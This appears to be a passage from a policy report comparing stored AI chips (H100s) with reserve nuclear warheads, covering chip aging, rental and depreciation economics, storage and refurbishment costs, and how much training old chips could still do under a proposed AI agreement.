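H100s have existed only since 2022, so nobody can have stored one for a decade. Based on the physics, most would probably still work after careful storage, and the first problems would probably appear in power supplies, cooling and connectors. An owner can check by running some of the chips at full load and switching them off again, which nobody can do with a warhead. Under an AI agreement, the owner would need the inspectors' permission for these tests, because forbidden work also starts with switching the chips on.

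### Drivers, firmware and spare parts

A GPU needs several layers of software. Firmware stored on the board starts it and controls its power and memory. A driver lets the server's operating system send it work. CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, runs on top of the driver, and most AI programs depend on it. When Nvidia ends support for a generation of chips, it stops adapting new versions of these tools to them, and later it stops fixing security flaws in the old versions.

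It has tended to do this after eight or nine years. Cloud companies retire the chips at about the same age. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* gives the dates on which Microsoft's Azure cloud service withdrew machines that used them:

| Data-center chip | Launched | Nvidia dropped it from new CUDA versions | Azure withdrew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | December 2022 | August–September 2023 |
| P100 | 2016 | August 2025 | August–September 2023 |
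| V100 | 2017 | August 2025 | September 2025 |

If Nvidia treats later models similarly, the A100 would leave new versions of CUDA in about 2028 and the H100 in about 2030.

A chip still works after Nvidia stops supporting it. An owner who has kept the old driver, tools and operating system can run the same programs on it as before. Running new programs is harder because other developers follow Nvidia and stop building their software for the old generation. Engineers may then have to adapt a new model themselves. A government with a few dozen good programmers could manage this, but a small company renting out old servers might not find it worthwhile. Unpatched security flaws are also less of a problem for an isolated government cluster than for a public cloud.

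A server's hardware and software must stay compatible. An eight-chip H100 server contains switches that connect the GPUs, and the program that sets up those switches must match the driver's version. Clusters also need network cards, optical cables and larger switches to connect the servers. If a switch is no longer sold, owners can take one from another server, but each server they strip makes the reserve smaller. It would be sensible to store a reserve of H100s as complete clusters, with spare parts and copies of all the software, and to start one up occasionally.

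The warhead circuits from the 1980s that still work but have no spares pose similar problems. But a chip owner may depend on a single foreign company. Governments outside the United States cannot compel Nvidia to keep making a part or fixing a driver.

### Why owners retire working chips

An owner has a reason to switch off a working chip when the income from it no longer covers the cost of running it. If r is the hourly rent, u the share of hours in which someone rents the chip, and c the hourly cost of power, space, staff and repairs, the chip earns its keep as long as

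u × r > c

The purchase price does not appear in the formula because the owner has already spent that money, so a company can be right to keep running a chip even if it regrets buying it.

In September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200, from Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, rented for $6.75. 정 (2026) reported these prices, which come from a trading platform run by Ornn, in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* for a Korean news site. The illustrative costs below assume that each H100 accounts for 1.3 kilowatts of its server's power and each B200 for 1.8, that cooling adds 30 percent, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. They also assume that space costs $150 a month per kilowatt and that customers rent the chips 80 percent of the time.

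| Per chip, per hour | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $2.62 | $5.40 |
| Electricity | $0.17 | $0.23 |
| Space | $0.27 | $0.37 |
| Staff, network and repairs | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Left over | $2.03 | $4.65 |
| Left over per kilowatt | $1.56 | $2.58 |

An H100 costs about 59 cents an hour to run. Switching it off would save money only if its rental price fell to about 74 cents an hour.

Many data centers cannot get more electricity, however, and there an H100 takes up power that a newer chip could use. In this example, each kilowatt earns $1.02 more per hour with B200s. Suppose a B200 costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, and lasts five years. Without interest, the purchase costs about 63 cents per kilowatt per hour, so the owner gains by replacing the H100. With interest at 16 percent, it costs about 97 cents, which removes almost all the gain, so expensive credit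 can keep old chips in use. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, notes that yields on some bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, have recently exceeded 16 percent.

Replacing an H100 also does not mean scrapping it. The owner can sell it to someone who has spare power.

How soon replacement pays depends on how much better each generation is. Nvidia's specifications give these figures for ordinary 16-bit calculations:

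| Chip | Announced | Trillion operations per second | Maximum power of the chip | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 watts | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 watts | 1.41 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 2,250 | 1,000 watts | 2.25 |

Energy efficiency rose 1.8-fold from the A100 to the H100 and 1.6-fold from the H100 to the B200, or about 30 percent a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, over a longer period, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had improved by about 40 percent a year and their performance per dollar by about 30 percent a year.

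The gains can be much larger for particular jobs. Kshirsagar cites inference four to five times as fast on Blackwell as on the H100. His follow-up, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, cites an index from the data company Silicon Data on which Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient. Newer chips have hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks, and large groups of them share data faster. Nvidia says a chip from the generation after Blackwell, Rubin, can do five times as many 4-bit operations for inference as a Blackwell chip. A company that serves a very large model to millions of users benefits from all these improvements, while a company running small models may see little more than the basic 1.6-fold gain per watt.

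Performance per dollar is harder to measure because prices change. Kshirsagar puts an H100 at roughly $30,000, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, a buyer gets 1.7 to 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per dollar from a B200 as from an H100. Renters gained much less because the chips' owners took much of the potential savings by charging higher rent for the B200. At Ornn's September prices, a dollar bought only about 10 percent more 16-bit operations on a B200 than on an H100.

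### The dispute over useful life

When a company buys a chip, it records the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, a practice called depreciation. If it spends $40 billion on hardware and expects a six-year life, it records a cost of nearly $7 billion a year. With a three-year life, the cost would be about $13 billion a year and profits would be correspondingly lower, so investors strongly disagree about how long chips last.

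Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave all used a six-year depreciation period in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Two smaller cloud companies used shorter periods, five years at Lambda and four at Nebius. Amazon, however, had already cut the estimated life of some AI hardware from six years to five because technology was developing faster, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had adopted six years by 2023, before most of the spending on AI chips, and their experience was mainly with ordinary servers.

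Kshirsagar argues that the chips last one to three years, about half as long as these schedules assume. He bases this partly on the Google architect's estimate of wear and partly on obsolescence. If competitors have chips several times as fast, a three-year-old chip may no longer be economical to use, even if it still works. The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, made a similar case. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and his fund bet against Nvidia's shares.

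The industry replies that old chips move to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE's analysts expect a GPU to spend its first two years training leading models, the next two running models for users who want quick answers, and the last two on jobs that can wait, such as processing documents in bulk overnight. This schedule is a projection, and many of the companies it covers sponsor or buy research from the analysts' firms. The same analysts expected the large companies to settle on five years.

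In a follow-up, Kshirsagar doubted that there are enough buyers for so many used chips. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-center equipment a year, far more than the companies that would want old chips could absorb. Buyers also need a site with power and cooling, and most organizations that have one already own GPUs. He cited December 2025 rents of $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, and concluded that renters were paying little more than the cost of operation.

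That last step looks wrong. With the costs assumed above, an H100 rented at $2.10 an hour would still earn its owner more than a dollar an hour after expenses, enough to recover the chip's $30,000 price in a little over three years. Recovering the price of its server as well would take longer. The rent was low for an owner hoping for a good return, but it was no reason to switch the chip off.

Several companies have kept chips for much longer than three years. The machine types that Azure retired were seven to nine years old, although Microsoft may have installed some of the chips later. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites an analysis in which the research firm Alpine Macro says Google still fully uses seven- and eight-year-old versions of its own AI chips. It adds that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape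 of Compute Curve*, an executive at a GPU cloud says his company still runs GPUs that have no accounting value left. All these sources have an interest in long chip lives, but a chip still in profitable use after seven years is good evidence that chips can earn money for that long.

DSHR's Blog (2026) calls it very generous to assume that chips more than two generations old can pay for their power, cooling and space. The A100 now tests this view, since the H100, the B200 and Rubin have all followed it. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) reports that one small provider, Massed Compute, was still listing A100s at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour in October 2026. An A100 costs around 40 cents an hour to run, by the method used above.

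Chips may stay useful for years without repaying their buyers. Blockworks reports an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that companies outside China earned $25 billion from AI computing in the first quarter of 2026 and recorded $21 billion of depreciation. The remaining $4 billion would have to pay for electricity, staff and interest. If chips lasted half as long as the accounts assume, depreciation would be about $42 billion and the business would run a large loss. Six years may be too long a lifespan for investors to assume, even though chips clearly stay useful for more than two or three.

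### Rental and resale prices since 2023

Most large customers rent GPUs on contracts of several months or years, so contract prices are a better guide than advertised hourly rates. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants about contract prices every month. The price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of $2.70 to $3.40 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in the first half of 2023. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. From the middle of the 2023 range, the price fell by about 44 percent in two and a half years and then rose 38 percent in five months.

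The recovery continued later in 2026, but the available prices come from different indexes and do not form a single series:

| Date | Measure | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.70–3.40 |
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.10–2.70 |
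| September 2026 | Ornn's platform | $3.28 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Transactions with GPU clouds | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median of 36 advertised rates | $3.53 |
| November 2026 | Silicon Data's index | about $3.11 |

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives both October figures, which differ by almost 30 percent for the same chip in the same month. Ornn's price was also volatile, rising from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month. The November figure comes from 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report, which says Silicon Data's index had risen almost 60 percent in a year. The index was still below its level in September 2024, when it began.

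CoreWeave's chief executive told investors in November that prices for its A100 and H100 families had also risen, by 30 to 50 percent in one quarter. In August he had said that older chips were renting at prices last seen years before, according to Fortune's *coreweave ceo michael intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026). The increase may not have reached every provider, since Massed Compute's October price of $1.35 for an A100 was no higher than Silicon Data's figure from the previous December.

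Resale prices are less well documented. The company Barkr publishes an index of used-GPU prices, which rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026. The index adjusts for hardware quality, so the rise is not simply due to newer models entering the used market. Barkr notes that hourly H100 rents fell 60 to 70 percent from their 2024 peak over roughly the same period. Resale prices can rise while rents fall because a buyer pays for several years of expected income rather than just current use. However, the index covers GPUs in general and comes from a single seller, so it is weak evidence of what a particular used H100 would fetch.

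### How scarcity reverses depreciation

A renter who can use either an old chip or a new one will compare how much work each does for the money. If q is the amount of work a chip does in an hour, the old chip's rent should settle near

r(old) = r(new) × q(old) / q(new)

If a new chip does four times the work of an old one and rents for $4 an hour, the old one should rent for about $1. If a shortage pushes the new chip to $8, the old one should rent for about $2, although nothing about it has changed. Normally manufacturers respond to high rents by making more new chips, which brings both rents down. When they cannot make enough, the old chip can become more expensive as it ages.

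This seems to have happened in 2026. With raw 16-bit speeds and Ornn's B200 rent of $6.75, the formula gives a rent of $2.97 for an H100, close to the $3.28 that renters were paying. The H100 rented for about half as much as a B200, roughly in proportion to its computing power, with no obvious discount for age.

SemiAnalysis reports that demand from AI agents and image and video generators grew faster than supply. Memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or dropped plans for new clusters. By March 2026 it was nearly impossible to rent an H100 on any terms, and customers were renewing contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. The Korean report from September likewise describes companies turning to H100s because they could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents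 to drop sharply as cheaper computing on Blackwell became available.

Tighter credit may explain part of the later increase in rents. The financial website ZeroHedge, cited in the Chinese-language report, suggested that lenders had started to lend less against chips, which forced would-be buyers to rent. If so, the sale price of the same chips might fall even as rents rise.

The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply over a few weeks, and brokers say in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* that some AI startups rented more servers than they needed. But rental prices are still mixed. In the last week of November, they rose for the H100, the H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) and the B200, and fell only for the newer B300, according to EconoTimes'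 *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If supply does catch up, H100 rents will fall again by the same formula, perhaps quickly.

### Premise 2 as a claim about market value

H100 rents have not consistently supported premise 2, that stored chips lose their usefulness within a few years. They seemed to support it in October 2025, when one-year rents had been falling by about 21 percent a year, a rate that would halve them every three years. A year later, the H100 was four years old and rented for about as much as it had in 2023.

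The three-year halving differs from the half-life of tritium because tritium decays at a fixed rate, while a chip's price depends on how many better chips are for sale, how many people want to use them, and the cost of borrowing. The H100 has about 44 percent of a B200's raw speed, and the gap with Rubin is wider. But its absolute price has fallen and risen again, and anyone who signed an agreement in 2025 assuming that H100s would soon be nearly worthless would have been wrong by the end of 2026.

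The premise that stored chips become obsolete is more plausible over ten years. Large cloud providers did eventually retire the K80 and P100, and someone who stored H100s until 2035 under ordinary competition would probably find little demand for them. But an AI agreement might change that competition. If it limited the production of new chips, fewer better chips would be available to push down the H100's price. If it mainly limited what people could do with chips, demand could collapse and make even new ones cheap.

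## What it costs to keep each reserve usable

Upkeep is the main cost of holding warheads in reserve, since a government gives up almost nothing by leaving them unused. With stored AI chips, the owner's main cost is the income the chips could have earned. On the assumptions set out below, guarding, inspecting and restarting a stored H100 would cost about $5,000 over ten years, while the owner would forgo perhaps $43,000 in rent after expenses. A reserve warhead could cost from under $1 million to almost $80 million over ten years, depending on how much of the cost of the supporting laboratories and factories is included.

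### Life-extension programs

The largest expense for a particular warhead type is the life-extension program that deals with its aging parts. According to NNSA, engineers examine every component and decide whether to reuse, refurbish or replace it. The work moves from a concept and a feasibility study through design and engineering to a first unit and then full production. NNSA does not commit to a cost baseline until development engineering is under way, which can be years after the start.

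The B61-12 bomb program is the most recent to finish. Design and development began in 2008. According to NNSA (2025), workers completed the first bomb in November 2021 and the last in December 2024. They refurbished, reused or replaced all the nuclear and non-nuclear components, combined four older versions of the B61 into one, and added a tail kit to make the bomb more accurate. The program took about 16 years and should keep the bombs in service for at least another 20.

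NNSA says it finished the B61-12 upgrade on schedule, but the schedule had changed. It had planned to complete the first bomb in March 2020, but doubts about how long some capacitors would last delayed it by about 20 months. Early cost estimates rose from $4 billion to $8 billion and then $10 billion, according to Gronlund and colleagues. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in September 2025 that the official estimate had risen from $7.3 billion in 2012 to $8.0 billion in 2023. Breaking Defense's *US completes $9B B61-12 nuclear warhead upgrade* (2025) cites a later NNSA report that put the total at around $9 billion.

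The W80-4, a warhead for a new air-launched cruise missile, is still in development. In 2020 NNSA expected to deliver the first one by September 2025 and to spend $11.2 billion on the program. GAO warned at the time on its web page *Nuclear Weapons and Forces Sustainment and Modernization* that this date was more than a year earlier than was reasonable according to the program's own analysis. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* now schedules the first warhead for September 2027, and NNSA is revising the cost to about $12.5 billion.

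### Cost per warhead

The cost of each refurbished warhead is classified, so GAO publishes only the percentage change. Outside analysts have usually estimated that NNSA built 400 to 500 B61-12s. At a total cost of $8 billion to $9 billion, that works out to $16 million to $23 million per bomb, or roughly $1 million for each year of added service. If NNSA makes 500 W80-4s, they will cost about $25 million each.

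Smaller jobs are expensive too. The W88 submarine warhead recently had what NNSA calls an alteration, a change of limited scope. The cost of the alteration rose from about $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion, mainly because the Defense Department asked for more work. The higher figure is around $7 million for each of the roughly 400 W88s.

These averages exaggerate the cost of refurbishing one more warhead, because NNSA pays for the design and testing only once. GAO's percentages make it possible to estimate how much of the B61-12's cost was for production. The total cost per bomb rose 9.5 percent, almost exactly as much as the cost of the whole program, so the planned number of bombs can hardly have changed. The production cost per bomb rose 17 percent. If production accounted for the entire $692 million increase, its original cost was

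$692 million / 0.17 ≈ $4.1 billion

and its final cost was about $4.8 billion, or 60 percent of the $8.0 billion total. That is $10 million to $12 million per bomb. The remaining $3.3 billion would have been much the same for a hundred bombs as for five hundred. On these figures, building half as many B61-12s would have saved only about 30 percent of the money. If design costs rose as well, production was a smaller part of the total and the saving would have been smaller still.

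Refurbishment is also effectively continuous. NNSA delivered more than 200 modernized weapons in 2023, the most since the end of the Cold War, and expects similar demand for at least another decade. At 200 a year, refurbishing a stockpile of 3,700 would take 18 or 19 years. By then, the first weapons refurbished would be nearing the end of the 20 years of service life that a program like the B61-12 adds.

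### What the reserve adds to the bill

The Department of Energy's budget lists upkeep by warhead type and does not separate reserve warheads from deployed ones. For fiscal year 2027, the department requested $27.4 billion for all its weapons work:

| Purpose | Request, billions |
|---|---|
| Routine upkeep and surveillance of existing warheads | $1.9 |
| Life-extension programs and new warheads | $3.2 |
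| Production staff, dismantlement and protection against sabotage | $1.4 |
| Factories and materials, including pits and tritium | $8.8 |
| Research, experiments and computing | $4.6 |
| Running, repairing and constructing other buildings | $4.8 |
| Guards, transport, information technology and pensions | $2.9 |

Most of these costs would remain if the reserve disappeared. The deployed warheads would still need tritium and the plants that supply it. Halving the number of warheads would not halve surveillance costs, because the laboratories need a reasonable sample of each type regardless of how many warheads there are. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) projects that the Department of Energy will spend $193 billion from 2025 to 2034 on laboratories, factories and other support that cannot be assigned to a particular warhead type.

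The routine cost of keeping an old weapon can be very low. The B83 is a large bomb that the United States plans to retire, so NNSA is not extending its life. The 2027 budget request includes $21 million for maintaining and testing the B83, compared with $260 million for the W76, the most numerous submarine warhead. The B83 also depends on shared guards, laboratories and plants, which would exist without it.

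The best estimate of the cost of additional warheads dates from 1997, when Mosher compared keeping the United States stockpile at about 8,500 strategic warheads with cutting it to 3,500. Keeping the larger stockpile would have cost the Department of Energy about $190 million more a year, only 9 percent of its budget for managing the stockpile. Cutting to 1,000 warheads instead of 3,500 would have saved $90 million a year in components. In both cases the difference is between $36,000 and $38,000 per warhead per year.

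Consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so the equivalent today is about $75,000 per warhead per year. For the 1,930 warheads now in reserve, that comes to $145 million a year, or about $1.5 billion over ten years. Actual costs have probably risen faster than consumer prices, but even several times this amount would be a small part of the department's budget.

Refurbishing the reserve would add much more. If NNSA refurbished every reserve warhead once in 20 years and spent $10 million per warhead on production, the cost would average $9.7 billion per decade. The ten-year total would then be about $11 billion, or nearly $6 million per warhead. This estimate is probably too high, since the Defense Department exempts some inactive warheads from refurbishment and other types may be cheaper to refurbish than the B61.

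Giving up the reserve would save the country much less than the reserve's proportional share of the budget, because the deployed warheads would still need most of the same laboratories and factories. At the rate planned for 2027 to 2031, the department would spend about $290 billion in ten years. The reserve is 52 percent of the stockpile, so its share would be $150 billion if the whole budget were divided equally among the warheads.

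A reserve warhead also has no missile, submarine or bomber of its own, so retiring it would save none of the money spent on buying and operating them. The largest savings from nuclear cuts come from having fewer of these delivery systems. Mosher estimated that the cut to 1,000 warheads could save the Defense Department $16 billion by 2010, far more than it would save on warhead components. In *U.S. Nuclear Excess*, an Arms Control Association report, Reif and Sanders-Zakre (2019) calculated that a force of 1,000 warheads without land-based missiles would save $282 billion compared with the plans of the time.

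### How far the fixed costs are really fixed

NNSA has argued that the cost of the capabilities it needs is "essentially independent of the size of the stockpile", and that even 500 warheads would need much the same facilities. In 2010 it planned to cut the stockpile from about 5,000 warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500, while spending more than $175 billion over two decades on new factories, laboratories and refurbishments.

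The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, obtained the unclassified parts of that plan. Kristensen doubted the claim in *Nuclear Plan Shows Cuts and Massive Investments*. Taken literally, it would mean that a complex for 5,000 warheads costs as much as one for 8,000, which he says is plainly untrue. NNSA also had an obvious interest in showing that a smaller stockpile would not justify a smaller budget.

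Spending since then has nevertheless been closer to what NNSA predicted. The stockpile has fallen to about 3,700 warheads, but the 2027 request is 35 percent above the regular budget for 2026. In 1997 the department planned to spend about $4 billion a year, or $8 billion at today's prices, on a stockpile more than twice as large. Much of the increase is for replacing old buildings. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) counts more than $30 billion of major construction projects, whose combined cost overruns grew from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion between 2023 and 2025. One of them, a uranium plant in Tennessee, will cost $10.35 billion and should be finished in 2032, though the United States would need somewhere to process uranium even without the reserve.

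A smaller stockpile can still save a lot of money if it lets the government cancel or postpone an entire factory. In Mosher's example, the cut to 1,000 warheads would have saved $6.5 billion by 2010, mostly because the country could have waited at least 20 years before building a new source of tritium. Mosher assumed the source would be an expensive particle accelerator. The saving would have been several billion dollars smaller with commercial reactors, which the government eventually chose.

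Gronlund and colleagues similarly thought the government could cancel a planned plutonium building at Los Alamos, because existing plants could make enough pits if the arsenal shrank modestly. They also advised the government to delay the uranium plant until it knew how many new parts the stockpile would need, and to put off buying a second press for shaping explosives.

Pit production is probably the best opportunity for such a saving now. NNSA is preparing to make 80 pits a year and has requested $2.4 billion for plutonium work at Los Alamos in 2027 and $2.2 billion for a second site at Savannah River. At 80 a year, making new pits for all 3,700 warheads would take 46 years, while making them for only the 1,770 deployed warheads would take 22. If the government decided that reserve warheads could keep their old pits, it might need only a smaller second plant, or none. Once both plants are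 running, retiring the reserve would save much less.

Using the reserve could be cheap. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that expanding deployed forces to START II levels would cost the Defense Department between $100 million and $172 billion in one-time costs, not counting any new warheads (Breaking Defense, 2020). START II, an earlier treaty, would have allowed about 3,500 warheads. The low estimate is possible because existing missiles have room for warheads the country already owns.

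### Storing and restarting chips

The cost of storing chips is easier to estimate, since the work is mostly renting a warehouse and hiring people. The following example uses illustrative amounts and assumes the owner has moved 100,000 H100s, in 12,500 servers, out of their data center.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per chip, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with steady temperature and dry air | 250,000 square feet at $20 a year | $50 |
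| Guards | 50 people at $100,000, enough to have ten on duty at all times | $50 |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | $5 million a year | $50 |
| Test runs and small repairs | $10 million a year | $100 |
| Total | $25 million a year | $250 |

Over ten years, storage would cost $2,500 per chip. Small sites would cost more per chip because every site needs guards. If a warehouse held 1,000 chips and had two guards on duty at all times, the guards alone would cost about $1,000 per chip per year. The MIRI draft's rule on moving smaller clusters into larger sites would reduce this cost.

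Before the cluster could run again, technicians would have to return the servers to a data center, connect them and replace whatever had failed. If 5 percent of the servers need replacing at $300,000 each, and transport, cabling and testing cost another $600 per chip, the restart would cost about $2,500 per chip. That brings the ten-year total to $5,000 per chip, or $500 million for all 100,000 chips, about a sixth of what the chips alone cost at $30,000 each.

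The owner would also need a site that can supply the roughly 130 megawatts these servers draw, plus power for cooling. If the owner gives up the original data center, someone else will probably be using its electricity by the time the chips are needed. Keeping the site empty, at the $150 a month per kilowatt assumed earlier for space, would cost about $2,300 per chip per year, more than nine times as much as the warehouse, guards, inspectors and repairs together. The owner might have to pay this if the reserve is meant for quick use, since finding a new site could take far longer than repairing the servers.

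### The cost of leaving chips unused

Even with an empty data center, storage costs much less than the income the chips could have earned. Customers on one-year contracts pay for every hour, so at the March 2026 price of $2.35 from SemiAnalysis, an H100 brings in

$2.35 × 24 × 365 ≈ $20,600

in a year, more than two-thirds of its 2025 purchase price of around $30,000. Running it costs about 59 cents an hour, or $5,200 a year, which leaves roughly $15,400. This is about 60 times the yearly cost of warehouse storage. At September's rent of $3.28, a full year would bring in $28,700.

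The income would probably not stay this high for ten years. If rents fell by 21 percent a year, as they did between 2023 and late 2025, the H100 would earn about $43,000 after expenses over six years and then stop covering its running costs. If rents stayed at $2.35 for the whole decade, the total would be $154,000. An agreement that restricted chip production could keep rents high. One that banned most uses of the chips would leave them with fewer customers, which would reduce the income lost by storing them.

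Many owners have already promised this income to lenders. SemiAnalysis says that companies renting out chips like to sign customers for four or five years because the contracts help them borrow on good terms. Some H100 contracts now run through 2028. If a government ordered these chips into storage, the owners would lose the rent but still have to repay their loans, and customers who had paid in advance would want their money back. Governments might have to compensate both groups, or their companies would have good reason to oppose the agreement.

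At $2.35 an hour each, renting 1.3 million H100s for a year would cost about $27 billion, as much as the Department of Energy has requested for all its nuclear weapons work in 2027. Taking that many chips off the market would also raise the price of the rest.

Warheads have no comparable lost income, because nobody can rent one out and a whole warhead has almost no civilian use. Gronlund and colleagues note that once a warhead is dismantled, its highly enriched uranium can be diluted to make reactor fuel or medical isotopes. Plutonium is harder to use, and they recommended burying the surplus in glass or ceramic because turning it into reactor fuel would create security risks.

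The ten-year costs on these assumptions are:

| | One reserve warhead | One stored H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | $750,000 | $2,500 |
| Refurbishment or restart | about $5 million | $2,500 |
| Income lost | almost none | about $43,000 |

The cost of leaving a chip unused falls as the chip ages. In this example, an H100 in storage costs its owner more than $15,000 in lost income in the first year but only about $1,200 in the sixth. After that, the owner loses no income and pays only the $250 for storage. The warhead's costs do not fall in this way, because its tritium keeps decaying and it eventually needs another refurbishment.

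If an agreement bars an owner from running an H100, the owner loses the same income whether the chip is stored or destroyed. Destroying it saves only the cost of storage, about $250 a year, and the owner could not restart the chip if the agreement failed.

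## When an old chip still matters strategically

A stock of AI chips has a relative value, which is its share of the world's computing power, and an absolute value, which is what it can train or run. Its relative value falls whenever someone installs new chips elsewhere. Its absolute value holds as long as the hardware works, and can rise as researchers find ways to get better results from the same amount of computation.

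A stored warhead does not become less destructive when a rival builds more or better warheads. Missile defenses can make a reserve less useful, since 1,000 warheads do the damage of 500 if a defense stops half of them. A rival's more accurate missiles can also threaten the reserve before its owner has loaded it.

Whether an old chip still matters strategically depends on what its owner wants. A company competing for customers, or a government that wants the best AI in the world, needs a large share of total computing power. A government that wants to train one particular system in breach of an agreement needs a certain number of operations, regardless of how many chips others have.

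### A shrinking share

If the world's stock of computing power doubles every T months, the fraction of its original share that a stored stock keeps after m months is

2^(−m/T)

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which gives a doubling time T of 10 months. At that rate, a stockpile stored for three years would keep 2^(−3.6), or about 8 percent, of its original share of the world's computing power. A 5 percent share would fall to 0.4 percent.

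The latest figure, from October 2026, is that new capacity doubles every nine months. Epoch AI measured the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The formula needs the growth rate of the total stock rather than of sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. Nine months is therefore a reasonable T for the next few years. The stock has recently grown faster than this because sales rose about sixfold in 2023. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

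| Basis of the estimate | Growth per year | T, in months | Share left after 3 years | Share left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 | 8% | 1.6% |
| New chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 | 6% | 1.0% |
| World stock in 2025 | 3× | 7.6 | 4% | 0.4% |
| World stock since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 | 3% | 0.3% |

The last row uses a figure that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in quantity.

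If the total computing power ever sold grows 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the past two years make up 1 − 1/2.5², or 84 percent, of it. Older chips therefore add little to the total, whether or not their owners still run them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its totals for this reason.

The share also depends on how computing capacity is measured. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but chips that run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, also need a lot of memory and fast connections to one another. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If both rates continued, a stored cluster of H100s would fall to 1 percent of its original share of agent capacity in three years, compared with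 five years for its share of 8-bit computing power.

A single site can fall behind just as quickly. In September 2024 the largest AI data center had 100,000 H100-equivalents. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would now have about 7 percent of the largest site's capacity.

### What 100,000 H100s can still do

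The same 100,000 H100s can train exactly what they could train in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the chips run at half that speed, the time they need to reach the training limit in the MIRI draft, 10²⁴ operations, is

10²⁴ / (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 10,100 seconds

or about 2.8 hours. The draft has a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models that existed before the agreement, and the chips would reach that in 17 minutes. These times would be the same if an H100 rented for ten cents an hour.

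Scher and colleagues call their assumption of half of peak speed realistic but optimistic. A real training run gives a more conservative estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and needed about 2.8 million chip-hours for roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take about nine hours to reach 10²⁴ operations.

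An owner probably wouldn't spread such a small job over so many chips, because coordinating them would waste much of the chips' time. An owner who wanted to break the limit could run 2,000 of the chips at half of peak speed for six days and leave the other 98,000 switched off, or train a much larger model on all 100,000. The largest training run of known size took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, and 100,000 H100s could match it in about two months.

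Old chips can also run models that someone else has trained. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with 400 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte each, so it fits on one server and leaves 240 gigabytes for working data. A stock of 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies at once. If the best models become much larger, each copy will need several servers and the stock will run fewer copies.

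Scher and colleagues want to find the chips that already exist because, they argue, "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever fraction of the total those chips are. This is their reply to the objection that tracking new chips is enough because they will soon far outnumber the old ones.

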